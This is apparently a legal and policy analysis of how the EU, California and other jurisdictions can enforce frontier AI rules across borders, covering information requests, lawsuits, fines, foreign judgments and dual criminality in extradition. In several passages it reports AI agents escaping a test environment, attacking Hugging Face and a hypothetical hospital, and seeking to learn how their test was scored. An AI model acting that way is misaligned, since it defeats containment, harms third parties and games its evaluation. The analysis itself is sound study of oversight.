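None of this requires a European official to enter the United States. The company sends the documents, and testers in Brussels can use a programming interface. But the Commission cannot search a Californian office to check whether the company left anything out. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers object that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

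The Commission sent its first requests on 24 August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information". According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

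By October the Commission had confirmed requests to more than 30 companies, and Virkkunen had named OpenAI and Anthropic. Some questions concerned copyright. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the safety questions covered outside evaluation, how providers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models ran in environments they could not break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had both volunteered documents about their incidents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

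The Commission then pressed OpenAI and Anthropic on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, Uuk reports. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

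The Commission did not rely on American definitions at any stage, so it did not need to know whether the models exceeded California's compute threshold or had passed Washington's classified test.

### Why lawyers dispute the inquiry

The legal dispute is about an exemption in the EU's own AI Act for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption complicates the duty to report incidents, and it may also limit what the Commission can investigate. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He considered it a stretch to say that an agent escaping from a test had been put into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him and an unnamed Commission official, who replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing,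 but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

A weakness in the official's argument is that the exemption ends when a provider places a model on the market or puts it into service, and the text doesn't mention effects on the market. Hugging Face has customers in Europe, so there probably was an effect, but attacking a European company is not the same as offering to sell it a product.

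Stanciuc relays a better argument from Bloomberg's sources, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. OpenAI already sells such models in Europe. If the exemption removed every risk that arises before release, the word "development" in Article 55 would have little effect. Scannell could reply that the word covers only the development of models that later reach the market. The EU's courts will probably have to decide which reading is correct.

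The dispute has not so far stopped the Commission from questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. Both sell models that Article 91 covers, and refusing to answer would have exposed them to a fine before any court had ruled on the exemption. The dispute will matter more if the Commission tries to punish either company for what happened during the tests.

Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that several Chinese companies also received binding requests. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If Beijing applied this rule to the AI Office, a Chinese developer could be punished in China for answering a request without approval, or in Europe for not answering it. This conflict would remain even if China and the EU adopted identical definitions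 of a frontier model.

### Powers that arrived late

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines until a year later, as Tech Policy Press points out. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about three weeks before those powers took effect.

This gives OpenAI a defence unrelated to testing. EU law bars penalties heavier than those in force at the time of the offence, and in July 2026 the Act's fines for model providers did not yet apply. The Commission could avoid the problem by basing a fine on failures that continued after 2 August, such as inadequate risk assessments for models still on sale, or on a misleading answer to one of its requests.

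The gap also mattered in 2026, when European authorities wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities. Until August, the Commission could ask for access but could not fine Anthropic for refusing. National cybersecurity agencies could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models at all, because the Act gives that power to the Commission alone. From 12 June, when the US government barred non-US citizens from using Mythos, Anthropic would also have needed American permission to let a European inspector test it.

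Everyone in this dispute already accepted that Mythos was dangerous. The US government restricted the model for that reason, and the open letter that Uuk summarises names it as the leading example of a model with dangerous hacking abilities. At first the European authorities had no power to compel access, and then another government's order hindered them. Since August, the Commission has been able to demand access under Article 92, but only if Mythos falls under the Act. Anthropic could argue that the Act does not cover a version it never supplied in Europe. The definition of the market would then matter, rather than the definition of a dangerous capability.

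### Asking an authority in another country

If the Commission doubts a company's answers, it can look for better evidence from another authority. California's Office of Emergency Services has the developers' incident reports and risk summaries, but SB 53 doesn't list foreign authorities among the recipients of incident reports. Even before sending a report to a listed recipient, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the text. The law is stricter about the summaries, which only staff with a specific need to know may see.

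SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid sending a report to Brussels, but a court could treat the law's list of recipients as complete, and a cautious official probably would too.

Information can reach California more easily. The state's reporting form is open to any "member of the public", and the reporting section doesn't require that person to live in the state. An engineer at a Paris company that had been attacked could use it, and perhaps a European official could too. The office must review reports from developers, but it doesn't have to review reports from the public.

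The EU's AI Office would need a confidentiality agreement under Article 78 before it could share trade secrets, source code or other protected material with California's emergency office, and none appears to exist. It also isn't certain that an emergency agency counts as a "regulatory authority" under Article 78. A binding agreement could raise a constitutional question too, because US states need the consent of Congress for agreements with foreign powers, though in practice they sign many informal ones.

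If OpenAI is cooperating, the Commission can simply ask it for a copy of whatever it sent to California. SB 53 doesn't prevent a developer from disclosing its own report. The lack of an agreement between the two authorities therefore matters mainly when a developer is uncooperative, or when the Commission wants to check whether the developer told both the same thing.

Foreign regulators may also be able to get evidence from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 allows the FTC to share confidential files with foreign agencies and gather evidence for them, but only if the foreign case concerns fraud, deception or a practice "substantially similar" to one prohibited by the laws the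 FTC enforces.

Whether the FTC can help a foreign regulator depends partly on how closely the two countries' definitions match. If the European Commission suspected OpenAI of misleading customers about safety, the FTC could probably assist. If it suspected only an inadequate assessment of systemic risk, the FTC would have to identify a similar violation under American consumer law, and might not find one. Even where American law prohibits a similar practice, the FTC may decline to help.

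Government AI institutes can help with technical questions. Members of their international network can compare methods and results on publicly available models. But the network can't make a developer hand over an unreleased model, and neither can most of its members. The British and American institutes can share confidential results only as far as their agreements with developers and their own governments allow. The AI Office is a member with legal powers, but it can't use Article 92 to collect evidence for Britain or Japan, and Article 78's confidentiality rules still apply to whatever it finds.

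A lawsuit can make evidence public without any of these channels. In the complaint it filed against OpenAI in November, California states that the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The Commission was asking OpenAI about the number of incidents that same month, and its officials could compare the company's answer with California's figure without asking the state for anything. The two authorities may have counted different things, since "lost control" has no common legal definition, but a large difference would at least help the Commission decide what to ask next.

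In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues expect that many governments will want incident reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. A public complaint is a poor substitute. California filed its complaint four months after the attack, too late to help contain it.

### The size of the fine

The EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

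For the largest companies, maximum fines are much lower in the United States than in Europe. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. New York will allow the same for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. California would have to prove hundreds of violations to match one large European fine.

| Law | Maximum | Large company, €20 billion turnover | Developer with no revenue |
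|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €600 million | €15 million |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | Main penalty clause doesn't apply |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | The same | Main penalty clause doesn't apply |
| California Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | Depends on how the court counts | Depends on how the court counts |

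The last row of the table matters because California used that law against OpenAI.

### What California sued over

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His office had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena, a compulsory demand for evidence, on 30 September. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a provision on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The title page does not list SB 53.

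The state argues that OpenAI promised the public strict control over its experiments while it knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and take any profits from the alleged violations.

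Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. Neither point addresses the allegation that the company misled people before the attack.

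To win on the Unfair Competition Law's ban on fraudulent practices, Bonta has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. This spares him the difficult task of proving that the research model took more than 10^26 operations to train, or that the break-in was a critical safety incident. SB 53 could still apply indirectly, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

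The penalty could be small or enormous. If a court counted one violation for each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, the maximum would be

700 × $2,500 × 2 defendants = $3.5 million

If the court counted a million occasions on which a Californian read a misleading safety promise, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. Courts have counted violations this way. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of medical implants, at $1,250 per violation. The judge has wide discretion over the amount, so neither figure is a forecast for OpenAI.

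Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack, over risks from ChatGPT. Its claims rest on consumer protection, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). None of these claims requires a definition of a frontier model.

Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The accusation has been public since February, and OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. Bonta's choice in November weakens the claim that narrow AI definitions prevent enforcement. It doesn't prove that SB 53 is unusable, since prosecutors often prefer laws that courts have interpreted for decades. Where a general law covers the same conduct, a state with a gap in its AI law may lose a reporting duty or a convenient penalty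 but still have a case.

Under general law, a company that made no promises about safety would be harder to sue for deception, and nuisance claims against manufacturers have had mixed results in American courts. Neither deception law nor nuisance law requires a developer to report incidents to the state.

### Collecting a foreign fine

If the Commission fines an American company and the company doesn't pay, the Commission could try to collect in California, but courts in the United States have long refused to enforce other countries' penalties. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." A judge who enforced a foreign fine would be using local power to carry out another government's policy, perhaps one that local voters had rejected.

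California's statute on foreign judgments follows the same principle. It requires courts to recognise many foreign money judgments but excludes those for taxes or any "fine or other penalty". Enforcing a Commission fine is harder still because it starts as an agency's decision rather than a court's judgment.

Whether a foreign award counts as a penalty depends on its purpose, whatever the foreign court calls it. In *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016), a US appeal court ruled on a French order that a Californian art editor pay €2 million to the owner of rights in photographs of Picasso's works, because the editor kept infringing those rights. The US court held that the award was not a penalty, since the money went to the owner as compensation and not to the French state. European victims of an AI attack might therefore be able to collect damages in California even though the Commission could not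 collect a fine there.

American authorities would have much the same trouble in the other direction. If New York fined a French developer with no American assets, it would probably fail to collect the fine in a French court, because the payment would be a penalty owed to a foreign state. None of these obstacles would disappear if the two places adopted the same definition of a frontier model.

Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition service from photographs it collected online. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not complied with its order, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The authorities readily applied the EU's definitions to Clearview, but the company had no office in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable.

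### Why a large company usually pays

Unlike Clearview, OpenAI has customers in Europe. Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a Commission decision imposing a fine is enforceable in every member state. National courts check only that the decision is genuine, and only the EU's Court of Justice can suspend enforcement. Bailiffs could then seize OpenAI's European bank accounts and the money European customers owe it.

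A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, including €4 billion from Europe, would face a maximum fine of €600 million, or about 55 days of its European revenue. If revenue is a fair measure of its loss, leaving Europe to avoid the fine would cost more than the fine within two months. A company that made little profit in Europe might still choose to leave.

The Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, reserved this power for "extreme cases" when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, as Cornelißen reports. The threat is credible against a company that delivers its model through servers, because the company can switch off European access and the Commission can easily check whether it has.

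Fear of political retaliation may constrain the Commission more than the difficulty of collecting a fine. The EU has so far failed to win President Trump over to a global AI pact, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. A large fine on an American company could provoke a trade dispute. To avoid one, the Commission might choose a smaller fine or accept promises of better conduct, even if it had a strong legal case.

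### A developer with nothing in Europe

The developer could instead be a small laboratory outside the EU that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights for free. It would have no revenue, no European staff and no European bank account.

The first difficulty is the definition of placing a model on the EU market. The laboratory may argue that it never did so, because it gave the weights away and conducts no commercial activity. The Commission would reply that a free download can be a commercial supply, and its argument would be stronger if the laboratory were using the release to attract investors or customers. If the Act applies, the laboratory must appoint a European representative, because the exemption for open-source models does not cover models with systemic risk. A laboratory that ignored the rest of the Act would probably ignore this duty too.

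Testing the model is easier than with OpenAI, because the AI Office can download the weights and run as many tests as it can afford without anyone's permission. But it can't learn from the weights what safety tests the laboratory carried out, what the laboratory knew about the dangers or exactly how it trained the model. The Commission would have to ask the laboratory for those records, and the laboratory could ignore the request.

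The maximum fine would be €15 million, but the Commission could not collect it. An order to withdraw the model would achieve little more. A hosting platform with a European office would probably remove the file, and European companies that had built products on the model might have to stop selling them. But attackers would keep their copies, and anyone could upload the weights elsewhere.

| Step | Large US company with European customers | Laboratory that only publishes weights |
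|---|---|---|
| Binding the developer | Clear for models on sale, disputed for tests | Disputed if it has no commercial activity |
| Getting answers | Fines and market access give it reason to reply | It can ignore the letters |
| Testing the model | Needs access from the company | Needs only a download |
| Setting a fine | Up to 3% of turnover | Up to €15 million |
| Collecting it | From European accounts and customers | Nothing to collect in Europe |
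| Removing the model | The company can switch off access | Copies remain |

A broader definition would settle the first row of the table for the laboratory but leave most of the other rows unchanged. The Commission would still need the laboratory's home government to use its own powers to get the records or stop the people responsible, and the laboratory might not have broken any law in that country.

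## Dual criminality in extradition and legal assistance

Extradition is the surrender of a suspect or convicted person to another country for trial or punishment. Under the dual-criminality rule, also called double criminality, a state extradites only if the conduct would be a crime under its own law as well as the requesting state's. The rule is one of the oldest in international criminal law, and it is an obstacle for a government that wants help against people who have broken no law where they live. The UK Supreme Court's *El-Khouri v Government of the United States of America* (2025) describes it as a central feature of extradition law.

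One reason for the rule is reciprocity. The judges in *El-Khouri* wrote that Britain should grant other states "the jurisdiction which we claim for ourselves but no more". The rule also protects people from foreign laws that reach too far, since a person sought may spend months in custody or on bail. A third reason is legality, the principle that a state may punish people only under a law clear enough for them to follow. The law report *Norris v. Government of the United States of America and Others* (2021) lists legality among the issues. Currie, in *When (and Where) Is a Crime a Crime?*, argues that dual criminality is a principle of fundamental justice under Canada's constitution because courts use it well beyond extradition, whenever they measure foreign conduct against their own criminal law.

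### How a court applies the rule

A court applying the offence test checks that the elements of the foreign crime match those of a domestic one. A court applying the conduct test considers whether the conduct alleged in the request would be any crime if it had happened at home. The American crime of price-fixing, for example, doesn't require dishonesty, but the English crime of conspiracy to defraud does. These two crimes could never match under the offence test, even if the suspect had been dishonest.

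In 2008 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, chose the conduct test in *Norris v United States*. The UK Supreme Court explains that the offence test had long complicated and delayed extradition because judges had to study the elements of every foreign crime. It adds that almost all common-law countries use the conduct test. Under that test, differences in vocabulary matter much less than they seem to. If hiding a deadly AI accident were a crime in two countries, it wouldn't matter that one called the accident a "critical safety incident" and the other a "serious incident".

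Some facts are local to the country requesting extradition, so the court has to transpose them to its own. In one case from Georgia, a woman was the passenger in a car whose driver shot another motorist. The English judges imagined the same shooting in England and considered whether she would have been an accessory under English law. The court can transpose institutions too. According to the New Law Journal, an earlier judgment in the *Norris* case held that interfering with American justice could be an extradition offence even though the officials involved had no exact counterpart in Britain.

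British courts also look at where the suspect acted. El-Khouri, who lived in the UK, allegedly made almost $2 million by trading on stolen information about six American companies. He traded through a broker in Britain and did almost nothing in the United States except pay for a hotel room. Both sides agreed that his conduct, if proved, was insider dealing under British law. But because he had acted outside the United States, the statute required the judges to imagine the reverse case, in which a man in America traded through an American broker on secrets about British companies. British insider-dealing law would not reach that man, so the court refused extradition on jurisdictional grounds, even though the two countries' definitions of the crime matched.

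The crime must also be serious enough, which in Britain means that both countries' laws must allow a sentence of at least 12 months. This threshold applies to the maximum sentence a judge could impose, so a suspect who would probably get a fine can still be extradited.

Countries differ on which date's law they use for the comparison. In the case of former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, the House of Lords ruled in 1999 that the conduct must have been a crime in Britain when it took place. This removed most of the torture charges, because Britain had made torture abroad a crime only in 1988. In the Canadian case of Meng Wanzhou, the parties used Canadian law as it stood when the government authorised the extradition hearing. A new AI offence would help with requests about later conduct under either approach, but under the British one it could not help with a model that a company had already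 trained.

### The Love Bug, a price-fixer and a Huawei executive

In May 2000 a computer virus known as the Love Bug spread worldwide by email and caused an estimated $10 billion or less in damage. Internet providers traced it to a telephone line in the flat of Onel de Guzman, a former computer student in the Philippines, according to CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook*. The country had no law specifically against computer crime, so investigators spent more than a month looking for one that would fit. They settled on a 1998 statute about the fraudulent use of credit cards, passwords and other "access devices", but the government's chief state counsel advised that nothing in it dealt with hacking, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Law Not Applicable in ‘Love Bug’ Case, Official Rules*.

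The Philippines passed a law against hacking in June, but prosecutors could not apply it retroactively, and in August they dropped every charge. Cutler (2000), in *Philippines / Cyber Law*, attributes this solely to the lack of an applicable law and reports that the authorities had the suspect and the evidence. CBS News adds that prosecutors found too little evidence for an alternative charge of theft, so the missing law was the main reason but perhaps not the only one. Twenty years later, De Guzman admitted writing the virus.

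No court ruled on dual criminality in De Guzman's case, but a foreign extradition request would probably have failed for the same reason. The conduct test lets a court ignore the name of a crime as long as some domestic crime covers the facts, but it wouldn't have helped because Philippine lawyers had just spent a month looking for such a crime without finding one. Experts quoted by Cutler warned that countries without laws against such conduct could become havens for criminals.

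The United States wanted to try Ian Norris, the British former chief executive of a carbon products company, for fixing prices and obstructing the investigation that followed. A lower court had accepted that secret price-fixing could amount to conspiracy to defraud, but the House of Lords disagreed in 2008. It held that, without an aggravating feature such as misrepresentation or intimidation, an agreement to fix prices had not been a crime in England at the time. Parliament made dishonest cartels a crime only in 2003, after the events in the case.

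The obstruction charge against Norris survived. WilmerHale's *Destruction of Documents May Constitute Grounds for Extradition to United States* (2008) concluded that hiding evidence of a foreign crime can be extraditable even when the crime itself is not. The UK Supreme Court's *Norris (Appellant) v Government of the United States of America (Respondent)* (2010) dealt only with the obstruction charge. Norris lost that appeal, and later that year an American jury convicted him of conspiring to obstruct justice.

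Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, chief financial officer of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, at Vancouver airport in December 2018. The United States alleged that in 2013 she had lied to the bank HSBC about Huawei's relationship with Skycom, a company doing business in Iran. This put HSBC at risk of fines for breaking American sanctions, according to Lawfare. Canada had repealed most of its own sanctions against Iran, so a bank in Canada would not have faced that risk. Meng's lawyers argued that the fraud charge was a disguise for enforcing sanctions Canada had given up, Courthouse News reported.

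Associate Chief Justice Heather Holmes of the Supreme Court of British Columbia rejected this argument on 27 May 2020. The alleged wrong was lying to a bank in a way that exposed it to loss, which is also a crime in Canada. *United States v. Meng* (2020) treats American sanctions law only as part of the factual background that explains why the bank stood to lose.

The strongest objection to the *Meng* reasoning is that it lets prosecutors get around the dual criminality rule. If courts can consider foreign law as background, a state can enforce almost any regulation abroad by finding a lie connected with it. But the reasoning still requires a deception that would be criminal in its own right. Canada could not have extradited an executive for fraud if she had openly arranged a payment to Iran through a willing bank, because she would have deceived nobody.

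The extradition case continued after the ruling until September 2021, when American prosecutors agreed to suspend the charges against Meng and withdrew their request. She flew home, and China released two Canadians it had detained days after her arrest.

### Legal assistance and the cybercrime conventions

In mutual legal assistance, one state collects evidence for another's criminal case, for example by searching a server or obtaining bank records. Many countries apply dual criminality less strictly to these requests than to extradition, because handing over evidence doesn't itself put anyone in custody.

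The main treaty for computer evidence is the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime (Convention)* (2001). It had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). They include the United States, Britain, Japan and, since 2018, the Philippines. Each party must criminalize a common list of acts, including hacking and damaging data, and those crimes are extraditable if both countries' laws allow at least a year in prison. Where a party may insist on dual criminality before it gives legal assistance, the convention applies a conduct test, which is met if the act is a crime in both countries, even if they categorize or name the crime differently.

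Under the convention, help with preserving data is the easiest kind to obtain. When another party asks, a party must quickly secure stored data for at least sixty days and may not demand dual criminality first. In the hospital case, country C could have country B preserve the data centre's logs before anyone had decided which crimes to charge. To read the logs, C would have to send a fuller request, and B could then raise dual criminality.

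There is an exception for crimes outside the common list, where a party that requires dual criminality before it discloses data can reserve the right to refuse to preserve the data too, if it has reason to believe that the condition will not be met. The Dutch Treaty Database records that Andorra has made a declaration under this clause. Andorra could not use the clause to refuse to preserve the hospital logs, because hacking is on the common list, but it might be able to refuse for the records of a company that had only trained a model without permission.

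The convention also lets an authority send information to another country without a request, if it thinks the information might help a criminal investigation there. A company can also hand over its own data voluntarily. Neither route requires the countries' definitions to match, but the authority or company must be willing to help.

The newer United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, adopted in December 2024, has a similar list of crimes and the same conduct test. It requires dual criminality for extradition, but a state may waive this requirement if its own law permits. A state may refuse legal assistance when dual criminality is missing, but it does not have to.

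The Budapest Convention's duty to help collect electronic evidence applies to any criminal offence, while the UN convention's duty covers only the crimes it lists and any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A new AI offence with a maximum sentence of two years would therefore fall under the Budapest rules but not the UN ones. Under either convention, other countries could still refuse to help for lack of dual criminality.

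For now this is theoretical, because the convention is not in force. It needs 40 ratifications, and Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted three on 4 December, along with 96 signatories that did not include the United States. Vietnam, which has ratified, will treat the convention as a basis for extradition only with parties that do the same, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that states could not agree in January on the rules for their future meetings. Even if it takes effect, the convention will be of little use against developers in California unless the United States joins.

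### Which AI duties carry criminal penalties

Dual criminality can matter only if a breach is a crime somewhere, and none of the main frontier AI regimes makes it a crime simply to train a large model, skip a safety evaluation or miss a reporting deadline. California and New York rely on civil penalties, and Illinois appears to do the same. The European Commission and South Korea impose administrative fines, and South Korea's AI Basic Act reserves prison for people who leak secrets they learned in official work under the Act. The United Kingdom has no duties specific to frontier AI.

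China comes closest, with a Criminal Law provision that allows up to three years in prison when an internet service provider ignores a regulator's order to correct its security management and serious consequences follow. The offence could cover a chatbot company, but it was written for internet services in general and has no test for frontier models.

General criminal law also covers some conduct close to the new duties. In New York, knowingly filing a document that contains false information with a public office is a misdemeanour with a maximum of 364 days in jail, just too short for extradition from Britain. If the filer intends to defraud the state, it is a felony with a maximum of four years, which is long enough. An executive who lied in a filing under the RAISE Act could therefore face extradition from London in 2027, although the act itself provides only for civil penalties. Lying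 to an American federal agency carries up to five years. Italy made it a crime in 2025 to spread harmful deepfakes, but this applies to the person who spreads them, whatever model they used.

A prosecutor who wanted to extradite someone for training a frontier model would therefore need a law that doesn't yet exist. Suppose country C passes one under which anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations without a licence can go to prison for five years. The chief executive of the company that built Model X, whose training took 1.08 × 10^26 operations, now lives in London, and C asks Britain to extradite her on three charges.

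### Training Model X without a licence

The executive ran the training at a data centre in C, so a British court would ask whether the same conduct would be a crime if it took place in Britain. The company rented computers and used them to train a model. Britain requires no licence for this, so the conduct would be lawful there and the charge would fail the dual criminality test.

The charge still fails under the conduct test, because the only wrongful elements are the missing licence and the number of operations. If C had charged murder, the court could have ignored the local definition and looked at the killing. Here, once the court sets aside C's threshold, it is left with a number of operations that is not wrongful in itself.

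If the executive had moved to a country with its own licensing law, the outcome would depend on that country's threshold and counting method.

| Law of the country where the executive lives | How it counts Model X | Dual criminality |
|---|---|---|
| No licence required | Irrelevant | Fails |
| Licence above 10^25 operations | 1.08 × 10^26 | Met |
| Licence above 10^26, counting all reinforcement learning | 1.08 × 10^26 | Met |
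| Licence above 10^26, leaving out the model's attempts | 6.3 × 10^25 | Fails |
| Licence above 10^27 operations | 1.08 × 10^26 | Fails |

The table assumes that the law where she lives also carries a long enough sentence. If it does, extradition doesn't require equal thresholds. A country with a lower threshold than C's can extradite for every model that C's law covers, if both count in the same way. A country with a higher threshold can extradite only for the largest of those models. Extradition between the same two countries could therefore work well in one direction and badly in the other. Two countries with the same threshold might still disagree about Model X because they count reinforcement learning differently.

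A capability threshold would cause more trouble than a compute threshold. A British judge can compare 1.08 × 10^26 operations with a number in a statute. If C had instead made it a crime to train a model that passed a secret cyber test, like the one Washington uses for its voluntary reviews, the judge could not apply the test to the facts. The executive could also argue strongly that she could not have known what the law prohibited.

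C's prosecutors might try the approach that worked in *Meng*. Suppose C's law also fined data centres that rented computers to unlicensed developers, and the executive had assured the data centre in writing that she had a licence. C could then charge her with fraud for lying to the data centre and exposing it to a fine. A British court could treat the licensing law as background, and the charge might well meet the dual criminality test. But C could not bring this charge if she had never claimed to have a licence.

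### Lying to the regulator

The executive also visited C's AI agency and signed a statement that Model X had taken only 4 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold. C charges her with making a false statement under its frontier AI law. Britain has no such crime, agency or law, so this charge would also fail the offence test.

The request can succeed under the conduct test. She lied to a public body so that her company could keep selling its model. British law punishes dishonestly making a false statement to gain money with up to ten years in prison, no matter who receives the statement. The court would not have to imagine a British AI agency in any detail, and the threshold would only explain her motive for lying.

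This argument works only because money was involved. If she had lied merely to avoid embarrassment, C would need a different British crime. One candidate is a 1911 offence of making a false statement in a report required by an Act of Parliament, but no Act requires reports on AI training. A court would have to imagine a British reporting law as well as a British agency. The *Norris* judgments support substituting one institution for another, but if judges could also supply a missing statute, they could supply a missing licensing law too, and the dual criminality requirement would have little effect. Extradition is easier for lies told to obstruct a criminal investigation, because British law criminalises those in general terms and Britain extradited Norris for them.

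Where she was when she lied also matters. If she had emailed the statement from London, under *El-Khouri* her conduct would count as having occurred outside C. The court would then have to decide whether Britain would claim jurisdiction over someone abroad who emailed a lie to a British agency. In *El-Khouri*, the American government accepted that fraud of this kind has no extraterritorial reach, so the request might fail. British prosecutors could consider charging her themselves, since she would have lied in London, but they would need C's evidence that the statement was false.

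### When an agent breaks in

The last charge concerns a security test that the executive started from London. AI agents based on Model X left the test environment and broke into a hospital's computers in C. Hacking is a crime in both countries, and Britain claims jurisdiction over hackers abroad who attack computers in Britain, so swapping the two countries, as *El-Khouri* requires, does not defeat the charge. Neither country's hacking law mentions compute, revenue or frontier models.

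The remaining issue is the executive's intent. The United Nations convention requires states to punish unauthorised access "when committed intentionally", as does the Budapest Convention. In Britain, the basic hacking offence requires that a person intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. An agent can't be a defendant, so C has to show what the executive herself intended.

If she told the agents to break into the hospital's systems, the charge easily meets the dual criminality test, because the agents are then tools like any other malicious program. If she told them to get the highest score on a practice target and did not know they could leave it, she intended no intrusion, and Britain would refuse to extradite her.

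The hardest case is the intermediate one, in which she knew that agents had escaped from an earlier test and started this one anyway. If C's law punishes reckless intrusion, she has committed a crime there. Britain has an offence that covers recklessness about damaging a computer, but it still requires that she knew the access was unauthorised. Her lawyers would say she knew only of a risk. Because the conduct test depends on the alleged facts and not on the name of the offence, C's request has to allege facts from which a British court could find intent, such as a message in which she approved the agents' use of outside computers.

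The Hugging Face break-in resembles this middle case, because one team at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet weeks earlier. But nothing published so far shows that any employee intended the attack. A country seeking to extradite someone over it would probably fail because it could not show intent, even though the agents' actions would plainly have been criminal if a person had carried them out.

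States can widen the gap by adding conditions. The UN convention lets them limit the offence of hacking to cases where the hacker got past security measures or had a dishonest purpose, and Azerbaijan has entered a reservation under that clause. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored. Lawyers could argue at length over whether that purpose was dishonest and whose it was.

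Even if all three charges passed, the executive might be out of reach. France and China don't extradite their own citizens, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China. The Budapest Convention, which China hasn't joined, partly makes up for this. A party that refuses to extradite its own citizen for one of the listed crimes must, if asked, refer the case to its own prosecutors.

### Companies and administrative fines

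Extradition applies only to people, while almost every duty in AI regulation falls on a company, which limits the comparison between the two. C could prosecute the executive's company in its absence, but would then have the usual trouble collecting a fine abroad. Extraditing the executive would let C try her for what she did personally, but would not make the company publish a safety plan or withdraw Model X.

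The Council of Europe and UN cybercrime conventions both require states to hold companies liable when their leaders commit the listed crimes for the company's benefit, but both allow this liability to be criminal, civil or administrative. The UN convention adds that states should give legal assistance as fully as their laws and treaties permit in cases where a company may be liable for such a crime. Evidence against a company can therefore cross borders if the case concerns hacking, fraud or another crime, but not if it concerns only a missing incident report, which isn't a crime.

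Extradition and legal assistance agreements mostly don't cover administrative cases. When the European Commission investigates whether OpenAI assessed its risks properly, it isn't prosecuting a crime, so an American official could refuse to help without invoking dual criminality. The 2003 legal assistance agreement between the EU and the United States covers some administrative agencies, but only when they are investigating with a view to criminal prosecution. The Commission's cases would fall outside that agreement even if the EU and the United States defined a frontier model the same way.

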